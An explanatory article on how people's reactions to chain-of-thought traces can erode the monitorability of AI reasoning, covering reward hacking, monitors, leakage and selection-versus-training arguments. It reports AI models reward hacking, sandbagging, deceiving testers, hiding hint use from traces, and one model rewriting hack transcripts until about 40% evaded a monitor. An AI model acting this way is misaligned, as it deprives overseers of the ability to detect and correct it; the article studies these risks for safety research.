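# Human-mediated optimization pressure on chain-of-thought monitoring

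## Reasoning traces and why people monitor them

Human-mediated optimization pressure on chain-of-thought monitoring is a side effect of how people develop AI models. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer a question or take an action. Developers read these traces, or have other AI systems read them, to look for signs of cheating, deception and other misbehaviour. What developers read also influences how they train the next model. If their decisions happen to favour models whose traces look harmless, traces may become a less reliable guide to what models are doing, even though no one rewarded any model for a harmless-looking trace.

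### Training on outcomes

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over a very large body of text. Turning it into a reasoning model usually takes two more stages, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes as common practice. The model imitates long worked solutions, and then it goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is often a simple program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs tests on the model's code.

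*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes such a run in unusual detail. DeepSeek skipped the imitation stage for an experimental model, R1-Zero, and used a short template to instruct it to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and proper use of the markers, and did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

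The update compares attempts at the same question. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average reward of the 16 attempts, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If four of the 16 attempts are right, and we count only the accuracy reward (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Popular methods apply the same advantage to every token in the attempt, as Zarov, Course and colleagues note in *Avalon-M1* (2026). The reasoning therefore becomes more or less probable along with the answer it led to, even if nobody judges the reasoning separately. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, which is one reason developers choose tasks carefully.

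R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its traces grew steadily longer, reaching thousands of tokens, and it began to recheck its own work. Training did not reward either behavior directly. Presumably, longer attempts that included some checking were right more often, so training made them more common.

Rewarding results regardless of method also leaves room for reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or the grader instead of doing the task. The cases are often mundane. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training coding agents, a model was asked to fix a bug in the web framework Django. It ran a command that displayed the fix human programmers had already made, and edited the function to match. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of transcripts from an organisation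 that tests AI models, contains 103 cases that arose without prompting. In one, a model asked to make a training script run faster linked to the reference model instead of training a new one.

A rising reward doesn't reveal reward hacking, because a hack and an honest solution can earn the same score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) points out that the true objective is usually unavailable for an individual attempt, so researchers have had to infer hacking from later tests or anecdotes. This is why people want to read the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

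### Why an ungraded trace can be revealing

Before reasoning models existed, people could get traces from a chatbot by asking it to think step by step. That text was part of the chatbot's ordinary output, so training that rewarded it for looking helpful and harmless shaped its "thinking" in the same way as its answers.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with authors from most of the leading AI companies, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that training on outcomes makes the trace much like the activations, the numbers that a network computes internally. Both come between the question and the graded answer, and training shapes them only through what they contribute to a good result. So a trace may contain things that the reward discourages in an output, including an intent to misbehave. For example, a developer might penalise a coding model whenever its final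 message admits that its code does nothing but pass the tests. The model will probably stop admitting this, but the penalty does not apply to the trace, where noting it may still help the model write the code.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that training in effect searches for the traces most useful for reaching a high-reward answer, so a trace should contain reasoning the model uses to reach its answer, not only commentary on it. This reasoning can be surprisingly explicit, and Korbak and colleagues cite traces with phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

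All this assumes that the developer leaves the trace out of the reward, which developers do not always do. When DeepSeek-AI trained the full R1 model after R1-Zero, it added a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. Its helpfulness reward looked only at the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but its safety reward covered the whole response, including the trace. Computing part of the reward from the trace is direct grading. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding models for harmless-looking traces can teach them to hide their intent. The industry has a soft norm against direct grading. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that "all else equal" developers should not train traces to "look nice", but it allows that supervising the reasoning may sometimes be worth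 the loss.

### Necessity and propensity

That a trace is free to carry incriminating information does not mean that it will. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect it.

One is necessity, because some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing the reasoning down. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only upwards through the stack, so a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it back as input. Any long enough chain of sequential steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point. Because models learn from human writing, they tend to use the text as people would, so a reader can by default follow it. The gravest harms that researchers worry about, such as an elaborate cyberattack or a model copying itself out of its developer's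 control, probably need planning of this length. If so, some of the planning should appear in the trace.

The other reason is propensity. Models tend to write down their reasoning even when they could do the task without it. Korbak and colleagues think it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. The difference matters a good deal once there is any pressure on traces, because a model that needs its trace cannot stop reasoning in text without doing worse at the task, whereas a propensity can fade with little or no loss of reward.

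Neither reason guarantees that a trace will reveal misbehavior. Necessity implies only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The text could contain the innocent part while the incriminating part stays in the activations, and a model could in principle use words with meanings that no reader can decode. Some harmful acts, such as leaking a password, take hardly any reasoning. A model that can tell it is being observed might leave things out on purpose. Even without such a motive, traces can omit what drove an answer, which is the subject of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025).

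A stated plan to cheat is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a trace with no sign of misbehavior is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. That evidence is even weaker on tasks the model could do without writing out its reasoning.

### Monitors and monitorability

A monitor is a person or an automated system that reads traces, usually together with the model's actions, and flags suspected misbehaviour. Few developers could read more than a small fraction of the text by hand. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers now typically have one advanced AI agent review the actions and reasoning text of another. The developer can then block the flagged action, replace it with a safer one or investigate further. Large monitoring systems work in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes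 one that starts with probes on the model's activations, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent and finally people.

A monitor's true positive rate is the share of bad runs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good runs that it flags. A stricter threshold for flagging lowers both rates, so judging a monitor requires both. In METR's tests, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of bad runs at a false positive rate of 5%.

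Even with that accuracy, most flags are false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that 100 runs in 10,000 involve cheating. A monitor with METR's figures would flag 80 to 90 of those and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 honest runs, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. Someone has to check the flagged runs, and METR considers such monitors useful where there is capacity for that work.

How much the trace adds depends on what the monitor is looking for. METR found that access to traces made little difference for detecting reward hacking, which tends to be visible in the code, but was key to detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms and the output may look like an honest failure. The sandbagging result warrants some caution because most of those runs came from models that METR had instructed to underperform, and METR used another model to remove mentions of the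 instruction from the traces. METR acknowledges that the prompted cases are often obvious. OpenAI tested for a wider range of properties and found that reading traces worked better than reading actions and outputs alone in almost every setting.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell, from the information it has, whether a model has a given property, such as an intent to cheat. OpenAI stresses that it depends on both the monitor and the model. A more capable monitor may extract more from the same trace, and the same monitor may do well with one model and badly with another. Monitorability also varies by property, so a single score can't describe a model. For example, a monitor may be good at spotting reward hacking but poor at spotting flattery. The AI Security Institute reports that several of the properties that support monitorability are weakening.

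### The choices that shape a model

People intervene constantly in training, both during a run (one continuous stretch of training) and between runs, although descriptions can make training sound automatic once a developer has set up the reward. People's training choices fall into six rough groups.

- Environments. An environment is a task together with its files, tools and grader, and developers add, repair and remove them. Zarov and colleagues trained across 147 environments, and devote an appendix to reward hacking and to hardening environments against it. After finding copied solutions, the developers in *Maco-RL* deleted the project histories and spare copies of code that their models had been using. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a check of 14,601 task instances before training, in which 6.9% proved invalid.
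- Data. Developers select the solutions that a model imitates and the questions that it practises on. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 DeepSeek-AI collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a more conversational style.
- Reward rules. These fix what earns reward, how much and at what stage. In R1's second round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-AI used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.
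- Settings. Among them are the size of each update, the randomness of the model's word choice and the maximum length of an attempt. When DeepSeek-AI doubled R1-Zero's length limit at step 8,200, to 65,536 tokens, both its scores and the length of its responses jumped.
- Checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in a run, and someone has to decide which copy to develop further or release. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers might go back to an earlier one if monitorability falls during training.
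- Restarts. A developer who discovers a problem can halt the run, repair the environments and resume from a checkpoint that predates the trouble. Pauses belong here too. Anthropic stopped its higher-risk environments on unreleased models for several weeks in 2026 and added a new classifier before resuming most of its reinforcement learning, according to a statement quoted in the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*.

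Between runs a developer can also change the size or architecture of the model itself.

These choices build on one another. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, describes five successive training programs, each of which failed in a way that forced the next. In one run, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma worked on one or a few graphics processors. A large company has far more people and more formal procedures, but it also decides what to do next based on what happened last time.

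Developers sometimes change training after reading traces. DeepSeek-AI added new examples for R1 because people had found traces unpleasant to read, and it openly gave readability as the reason. A trace or a monitor's report may also influence other decisions, even when nobody intends to change how later models reason in text. A developer can keep the trace out of the reward entirely and still fix an environment or reject a checkpoint because of something in a trace. What happens to traces when nobody grades them, but people act on what they read?

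## How human decisions carry information from traces into training

In human-mediated pressure, people act on what they read in traces, and their decisions can change the kind of traces that later models write.

### A definition and a test

Human-mediated pressure requires that people's training choices depend on what traces or monitors showed, and that those choices favour some traces over others in later models. An engineer who fixes a typo in a task after seeing in a trace that the typo confused the model probably meets only the first condition.

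We can check the first condition by imagining that a training run had produced different traces but the same actions, final outputs, test results and rewards. For example, a trace containing "Let's hack" might be replaced with one that contains the steps of the same hack without comment. If the same team would then have set up the next run differently, information has passed from traces into training.

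The question is about the set-up of the next run, such as its environments, data and reward rules, rather than the model's weights, which depend slightly on the wording of traces even if nobody reads them.

Information theory offers a way to put a number on this. Let T stand for the traces, C for the team's training choices, and O for the actions, outputs and any other evidence the team had. Then the quantity of interest is the conditional mutual information between choices and traces, given the outputs:

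I(C; T | O) = H(C | O) − H(C | O, T)

The vertical bar means "given". H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(C | O) is an observer's uncertainty about the team's choices after seeing only the outputs, and H(C | O, T) is that uncertainty after the observer also reads the traces. The difference is the leakage, the number of bits by which the traces reduce uncertainty about the choices. If the traces made no difference, the leakage is zero.

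Suppose a hack produces the same output every time, and the model mentions it in half of its traces. If an engineer patches the environment exactly when the trace mentions the hack, the leakage is 1 bit. If the engineer follows the trace only nine times in ten, the leakage falls to about 0.53 bits. If the engineer always patches, it is zero. Now suppose the engineer always follows the trace, but only one trace in a hundred mentions the hack. The leakage is then only about 0.08 bits, but its effect can still be large, because that one trace may lead to the most important decision of the project.

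The formula and the thought experiment can disagree. If a model always announces its hack in the trace, the traces add nothing to what the outputs already imply, and the formula gives zero even if the engineer looked only at traces. The thought experiment still gives a positive answer because it involves a silent hack that this model never produced, and so it is the better guide to what happens once some models hack silently. The formula also requires probabilities over all the ways the project might have gone. Nobody has these, so the formula is more useful for reasoning about limits than for measuring a real team.

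Leakage can also build up slowly. People remember what traces showed, tell colleagues and write incident reports. The result is the feedback record, which is everything the people making training choices have learned from traces and monitors so far. A training choice made in March can therefore depend on a trace from January.

### Flag, patch, rewind

In the most familiar case, a team trains a coding model with reinforcement learning and runs a monitor whose output does not affect the reward. After a while, the monitor starts to flag more of the model's attempts. The team halts the run and looks for environments where the model has suddenly begun to succeed. In the traces from those environments, the model discusses overwriting the test file. The engineers protect the file, repair other environments with the same flaw, and resume training from a checkpoint saved before the problem began.

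This is sensible engineering. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* urges caution about penalising whatever a monitor catches, and says the first response should ideally be to use the evidence to change the training process.

The repair stops the hack in every future attempt, whether or not the trace reveals it. But the engineers found this flaw because the model wrote about it. Suppose the model also exploits a second flaw without ever mentioning it. Those attempts pass the tests and earn full reward, so the update makes both the hack and the unremarkable traces more likely. With each round of repairs, a larger share of the remaining reward for hacking goes to attempts whose traces don't reveal the hack.

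A hypothetical example shows how the mix of mentioned and unmentioned hacks can change. In a set of environments, a model exploits 100 flaws equally often. Its chain of thought mentions the hack for 60 of them and doesn't for the other 40. In each round, the monitor leads engineers to 70% of the remaining flaws whose hacks are mentioned and 10% of those whose hacks aren't, because some hacks are visible in the actions alone. Engineers fix every flaw they find.

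| | Voiced | Silent | Total | Silent share | Share the next check would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% | 46% |
| After round 1 | 18 | 36 | 54 | 67% | 30% |
| After round 2 | 5 | 32 | 38 | 86% | 19% |
| After round 3 | 2 | 29 | 31 | 95% | 13% |

The environments are much better at the end, with 31 flaws instead of 100, but the monitor now measures their quality less accurately. It found 46 flaws in the first check and would find about four in a fourth, a fall of 91%, while the true number fell by 69%. This is because the remaining flaws are the ones the monitor was always bad at finding. The monitor has not changed, and no model has learned to hide anything.

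Real projects will differ from these numbers in both directions. Engineers who learn of one flaw may search the code for similar ones and find silent cases too. But rewarding silent hacks might make the model mention hacking less in general, which the example leaves out.

A single patch made through this routine seems to give the model no incentive to conceal a hack, so a silent hack survives only if it happened to arise. But the routine keeps any silent hacks that do arise, and a large developer may repeat it many times. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more pessimistic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, warning that selecting against the reward hacking people observe might push a model towards misbehaviour that is more likely to go unnoticed. Neither argument is supported by measurements, and the size of the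 risk must depend on how often models hack silently to begin with.

A monitor reading that has fallen to near zero is hard to interpret. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports training runs that differed only in their random seed. The reading was near zero both in runs with little hacking and in runs that consisted almost entirely of hacking.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a related problem with OpenAI's o3 model. One test gives the model a goal, strongly nudges it to pursue that goal, and checks whether it will falsify logs along the way. At a late stage of capabilities training, 54.9% of samples contained reasoning about graders or oversight, and the model misbehaved in 95.2%. By release, after further training, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had come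 to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded.

### Pressure across successive runs

Korbak and colleagues come closest to a published account of this pressure, in a short passage noting that using a monitor to find and patch reward hacks "might put evolutionary pressure" on traces across multiple training runs. They do not estimate its strength, and they list how much direct or indirect pressure traces can withstand as an open question.

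Evolution requires inheritance as well as selection, and training runs can inherit from earlier runs. When a team rewinds to a checkpoint, the new run inherits the weights. When it trains a new model from scratch, it usually keeps its data, reward rules and repaired environments, all of which reflect past decisions. So selection can accumulate even if no weights carry over.

Traces can influence decisions about filtering data as well as patching. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on responses to detected misbehaviour, includes the option of running a classifier over a model's attempts and excluding those it flags as hacks from training. If the classifier relies on traces, it will remove the hacks that are explicit in the trace while keeping the rest. Leaving an attempt out of an update has much the same effect as setting its advantage to zero, so a program that reads each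 trace and drops the bad ones is in effect grading traces directly. The pressure is human-mediated when a person reads some traces and then decides, for example, to drop a whole source of data.

Filtering may also fail for reasons unrelated to traces. The essay cites experiments in which MacDiarmid and colleagues removed the hacks from one model's attempts and trained a second model on the rest. The second model still hacked, possibly because harmless-looking data can carry a model's tendencies.

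Information from traces can also reach training less directly, through the people who rate answers. In a common method, raters compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict the raters' preferences, and the reward model then grades a new model's answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that traces may affect these preferences if raters can see them. A rater might prefer the second of two equally good answers because the trace behind the first contained a remark about manipulating the user. The reward model is never given the traces, but it learns to favour features of answers that tend to accompany traces raters like. This probably transmits little information, since only differences that show up in the answers can affect the reward model. Developers can easily prevent it by hiding traces from raters.

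Checkpoint selection can help or hinder chain-of-thought monitoring. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats developers' decisions as a second layer of selection on top of reward. Developers decide which model to release using evidence that did not enter the reward, such as evaluations, interpretability tools and traces. Ideally this favours models with the motives that developers intended, but it may also favour a competent schemer, a model that has other aims and behaves well because it wants to be released. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* uses a simple model to show that removing only the schemers a monitor can detect makes both an aligned model and an undetectable schemer more likely. Human-mediated pressure can also help the monitor if a team picks the checkpoint whose traces are most revealing, along the lines that Korbak and colleagues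 suggest.

Finally, developers reuse the traces themselves. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes companies running their models on problems with checkable answers, then adding the answers or traces from successful attempts to the training data for later models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, and that the later models may inherit traces that are hard to monitor. This reuse could pass on damage to monitorability from any source, even if nobody reads the traces. Redwood Research thinks it very plausible that this matters more than the small amount of accidental grading that prompted the review.

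### Testing until the model passes

A team that repeatedly tests a model and adjusts its training will usually stop when the results look good. In 2025, a critic on the forum LessWrong raised this concern about the system card, or safety report, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The critic observed that Anthropic had run the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model and used the results to guide training. The unstated rule seemed to be to continue until enough tests passed and then release the result. Such a process guarantees a model that passes, but that model could be a deceptive one that recognised the tests, or one that had learned to behave well only in cases like those tested. The critic asked whether the report on a deceptive model would have looked any different. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had examined an early snapshot and advised against releasing it, but had not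 examined the released model.

Several Anthropic employees who had worked on the assessment replied in the same discussion. One said that most of the work was searching for new ways to make the model misbehave, not running a fixed set of tests, and that the team had not tried to train away everything it found. For example, when the model resorted to blackmail in some scenarios, the team avoided a targeted fix because it did not understand the cause and considered a narrow patch unacceptable. The employee agreed that iterating until the best searches find nothing would raise many of the same problems, but said that the team had not iterated very hard.

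Another co-author said the actual rule was to continue until the team was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. The team gave less weight to evaluations that had already informed training, but it had not reserved any evaluations for the end. The co-author also thought that a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up in some earlier snapshot. The employees stressed that the assessment was never meant to prove the model was safe.

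These replies address the objection about teaching to a fixed test better than the one about stopping. A changing search is harder to overfit, but if developers use its results to decide when to end training, a clean final result still partly reflects that decision. The dispute was about behavioural tests in general, but it also applies to traces whenever evaluators read a model's reasoning to judge how it did.

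OpenAI notes that developers also turn misbehaviour caught in deployment into new evaluations and then work to improve the scores. This process might continually select for models that misbehave only when they correctly believe no one is monitoring them, since that misbehaviour would not be caught and turned into evaluations. OpenAI says it has become significantly more cautious about overfitting to such evaluations but still considers them worth running.

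### Direct grading and spillover

In direct grading, a trace's score enters the update in the same run, without a human decision in between. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reaffirms that the company aims to avoid direct grading, which it expects to degrade monitorability if there is enough of it. Human-mediated pressure is slower and coarser, because a single decision may be based on thousands of traces and take effect only at the next patch or run.

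In spillover, training changes the traces even though it rewards only outputs and no person or program reads the traces. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two mechanisms. First, the same weights produce traces and outputs, so a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise and write safe-looking traces. Second, the model conditions its output on the trace it has already written. A safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking output more likely, so when the output earns a good reward, the update reinforces the trace that led to it.

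The researchers tested this with three small open models, averaging ten runs for each result. In each case they rewarded correct answers, penalised a feature of the output, and looked for the same feature in the trace, which they never penalised.

- A model submitted answers by calling a script that also contained the correct answer. The researchers randomised the answers, so reading the script was the only reliable way to succeed. They penalised outputs that mentioned this. The model went on submitting correct answers nearly every time, but its traces mentioned reading the script less often.
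- A model answered questions that came with a hint, again with randomised answers. After the researchers penalised outputs that mentioned the hint, the model continued to use it while its traces mentioned it much less.
- A model factored the derivative of a polynomial, with a penalty for writing out the expanded derivative in the output. The expansion disappeared from the traces as well.

The polynomial result is the least convincing because the product rule makes it possible to factor the derivative without expanding it, so the model may have changed its method and hidden nothing. In the other two tasks, the model could succeed only by still doing what its traces had stopped mentioning. The models did not need to write down the reasoning in any of these tasks, so the results are evidence about their tendency to write out reasoning more than about their need to do so.

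The researchers also tried two remedies. One uses separate models for the trace and the output, so they no longer share weights. The other removes the part of the update that reinforces a trace for leading to a safe-looking output. Together they eliminated the effect in the script task without much loss of reward, and mostly did so in the polynomial task. In the hint task they restored the mentions, but the reward fell almost to zero.

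If a company hid its traces from all staff and monitors, human-mediated pressure would end. Spillover would continue, and so would direct grading by any automated grader that still received the traces. These effects can combine. For example, an engineer who learns from traces that a model flatters users may add a penalty for flattering answers. That decision is human-mediated, and the penalty may then spill over into the traces and remove the remarks that revealed the flattery.

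### Hard cases

A trace may reveal a bug that tests on the outputs would also have caught. If a test had already caught it and a repair was under way, the trace changed nothing. If nobody had run the test, or the bug would otherwise have been found only one run later, the trace did affect training. There is no pressure on the chain of thought if the team would have repaired the bug just as soon when the model exploited it without mentioning it in the trace.

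Reading traces without acting on them is harmless when an outside researcher does it and the findings never reach the developer. It is less clearly harmless inside a company, because letting a run continue is also a training choice. A team that continues because the traces looked fine would presumably have stopped if they had looked bad. What people read also stays in the feedback record, where it may influence a later decision without anyone noticing the connection.

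The last case is a fix that removes the cause of a problem without targeting the wording of traces. The developers in *Maco-RL* deleted the project histories from which their models had been copying solutions. Suppose they had learned of the copying from a trace. They could instead have told the model to stop mentioning project histories. Both decisions would depend equally on the trace, so the leakage would be the same. But deleting the histories prevents the hack whether or not a model mentions it, while the instruction leaves the hack in place and removes the evidence. Leakage measures how much traces influenced a decision, but whether monitoring suffers depends on what people decided to do. Even the better fix involves some selection, since the developers would have repaired this flaw before others only because a model wrote about it.

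## Choosing among models versus training against a monitor

When a monitor flags a problem with a model, the developer can discard the model and train another, or keep training it until the monitor stops flagging problems. The researcher Matt MacDermott argued in March 2025 that these options are very different, even though the monitor helps determine which model survives in both cases. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* draws on his argument to decide how developers should respond when they catch misbehaviour.

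### Rejecting models and training them to pass

MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of ideas for training an aligned model, one with the aims its developers intended. The argument has three premises.

- Most of the ideas are bad. An idea picked at random produces an aligned model 10% of the time.
- The developer has a fairly good test, which 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass.
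- The test is easy to get around. For any misaligned model that fails, there is another with almost the same weights that is also misaligned but passes.

Suppose the developer saves the test for the end of training, discards any model that fails, and tries another random idea until a model passes. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. By Bayes' rule:

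P(aligned | pass) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%

Now suppose the developer also penalizes the model during training for failing the test. A misaligned model that fails needs only a small change in its weights to pass, and presumably a much larger one to become aligned. Training will probably make the small change. Nearly every model then passes, so passing is almost no evidence of alignment, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%.

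The 50% figure follows from the premises by arithmetic, but MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% figure is a guess about what training would do.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. MacDermott argues that this depends on how they pursue the target. If you look for a French speaker by stopping people in the street and asking them to translate a sentence, the first person who manages it probably speaks French. If you instead put up a poster offering a large prize for the translation, the first passer-by will look up the answer. Drawing models at random is like stopping people in the street, because it doesn't help a misaligned model pass.

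### What happens after many retries

Each draw has a 9% chance of producing an aligned model that passes, a 9% chance of producing a misaligned model that passes, and an 82% chance of producing a model that fails. The chance of accepting a misaligned model within k draws is therefore

0.09 × (1 + 0.82 + 0.82² + … + 0.82^(k−1)) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.82^k)

| Draws allowed | No model passes | Accepts an aligned model | Accepts a misaligned model |
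|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 31% | 31% |
| 10 | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| 20 | 2% | 49% | 49% |

Half of the models that pass are aligned in every row, so a pass is always equally informative. But the chance that the project ends with a hidden failure rises from 9% to nearly 50% across the rows. A developer who stops after one draw looks safer mainly because they usually have nothing to release. For anyone assessing a single released model, the relevant figure is the 50% of passing models that are aligned. A regulator deciding how many attempts to allow should also look at the last column.

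*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Beren Millidge, who compares tweaking a model until it passes to the problem of multiple comparisons in statistics, where a researcher who tests enough hypotheses will eventually get a positive result by chance. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Millidge similarly suggests more scrutiny for models that have gone through more rounds of adjustment. In MacDermott's example, a developer planning ten draws could look for a stricter test that only 1% of misaligned models pass. Such a test would be hard to find, but if 90% of aligned models still passed it, the chance of accepting a misaligned model within ten draws would fall from 43% to about 6%, and about 91% of passing models would be aligned.

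### Three objections

The calculation treats every idea as an independent draw. In practice the same people come up with most of a developer's ideas, using similar data and architectures, so the ideas are likely to succeed or fail together. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, in which case 20% of ideas work, or hard, in which case none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first draw still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure is evidence that alignment is hard. If the first pass comes on the fifth draw, the chance falls to 38%, and if it comes on the tenth, to 21%. A late pass therefore deserves less trust, even though the test is no less accurate. MacDermott agrees that the argument matters only if some ideas work and others don't. At a minimum, a developer should count the failures and report the count along with the pass.

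Developers also use the scores of earlier attempts to choose what to try next, rather than picking ideas at random, and they usually want the best score they can get, not just one above a threshold. MacDermott concedes this, and that developers can overfit to a test this way. But MacDermott replies that people in machine learning do the same with validation data, which they hold back from training and use to compare models, and that overfitting to validation data is much less of a problem than overfitting to training data.

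That is reassuring about image classifiers but may be less so about monitors, because a validation score is a single number, while a flagged trace can show an engineer exactly what triggered the monitor. The more a developer learns from each failure, the less the next model resembles a random draw. The number of possible feedback records also increases with how much the developer learns, which matters for any general bound on overfitting.

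The last objection is that 10% may be far too optimistic. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott accepts that the outlook is bleak in that case. Using a better test or combining tests helps. With a 1% base rate, a model that passes one test as good as MacDermott's has an 8% chance of being aligned, rising to 45% if it passes two and 88% if it passes three. These figures assume that the tests make independent mistakes. That is unlikely for two monitors that read the same trace, because both will probably miss a model's intent if the model leaves it out.

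### When training on the test could be better

A reply on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, objects that MacDermott holds the base rate fixed when training on the test might change it. The reply uses Bayes' rule in terms of odds, where a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9:

odds(aligned | pass) = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds(aligned)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as often aligned models pass as misaligned ones. In MacDermott's example it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Multiplying this by odds of 1/9 gives odds of 1, which is a probability of 50%.

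Both factors depend on how the developer trains. Training on the test may lower the likelihood ratio, but it may also raise the odds that a model is aligned before the test, and the product of the two gives the odds that a passing model is aligned. If the ratio falls from 9 to 1, a pass is no evidence of alignment, and training matches discarding only if it raises the base rate from 10% to 50%. If the ratio falls only to 3, a base rate of 25% is enough. Training on the test may also be much cheaper. In the example, discarding takes between five and six runs on average, and according to the reply, an organisation probably would not throw away more than a few runs costing $10 billion each.

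The reply gives timing as one reason that training on a test could make models more aligned. If a model's values form early and then persist, a test that a weak model cannot yet cheat might steer it towards good values, even if a stronger model could easily cheat the same test. The reply also disputes the conclusion drawn from the third premise. Suppose training penalises a model by 1 unit for failing the test but otherwise favours the failing version by 10 units. The penalty will then change little, even if the passing version's weights are very similar to the failing version's.

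Training on a bad test can make the test misleading, not just useless. The reply's example is a test that favours models for confessing few mistakes. A mostly honest model with minor faults will keep confessing to them, while a deceptive one can stop. The likelihood ratio for a pass then falls below 1, so passing is evidence that the model is deceptive.

The reply shows that MacDermott's conclusion doesn't always hold, but it includes no measurements of either factor, and expecting a fivefold rise in the base rate is optimistic. A developer who uses a test of known accuracy only to reject models can estimate the base rate from the share that pass. In the example, a pass rate of 18% implies a base rate of 10%. But after training on the test, nearly every model passes, and the developer can't tell from that result whether the models have become aligned or the test has stopped working.

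### Where real development falls

OpenAI came close to MacDermott's first strategy in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers during internal testing and acted beyond the scope of its tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Rejecting the model fits MacDermott's argument only if the next candidate is something like a fresh draw. A developer who keeps the weights, data and environments and changes whatever seems to have caused the failure is repairing the old model instead.

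We can extend MacDermott's example to cover repairs. Of the 1,000 models, 820 fail the test, and 810 of those are misaligned. Suppose the developer repairs each failing model once and discards those that still fail. The 10 aligned models that failed now pass. Some repairs to misaligned models fix the misalignment, some only hide it from the test, and the rest do nothing. If 10% of these repairs fix the misalignment and 50% hide it, 27% of the models that eventually pass are aligned, a much lower share than if the developer had discarded every failing model. The share rises to 51% if 30% fix it and 30% hide it, and to 75% if 50% fix it and 10% hide it. Repairing yields a higher share of aligned models than discarding roughly when repairs fix misalignment more often than they hide it.

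Most decisions about patches, settings and checkpoints fall somewhere between choosing among randomly drawn models and training against the monitor. Picking the best of a few finished checkpoints is close to choosing among random draws if nobody used the monitor while making them, although checkpoints from the same run are far from independent. Adjusting a setting after every bad report is closer to training, particularly if there are many settings and each new model starts from the old one's weights. It also matters whether a change removes a cause of misbehaviour or only the visible signs of it.

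Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes an experiment in which the model rewrote transcripts of reward hacks to make them harder to detect. Anthropic chose transcripts that its training monitor reliably caught. With one attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack remained detectable enough to count as a severe issue. With up to ten rounds, 50 edits in all, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks dropped below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second set-up unrealistically adversarial because it does not train against this monitor. The experiment varied the number of attempts and the feedback together, so it can't separate their effects.

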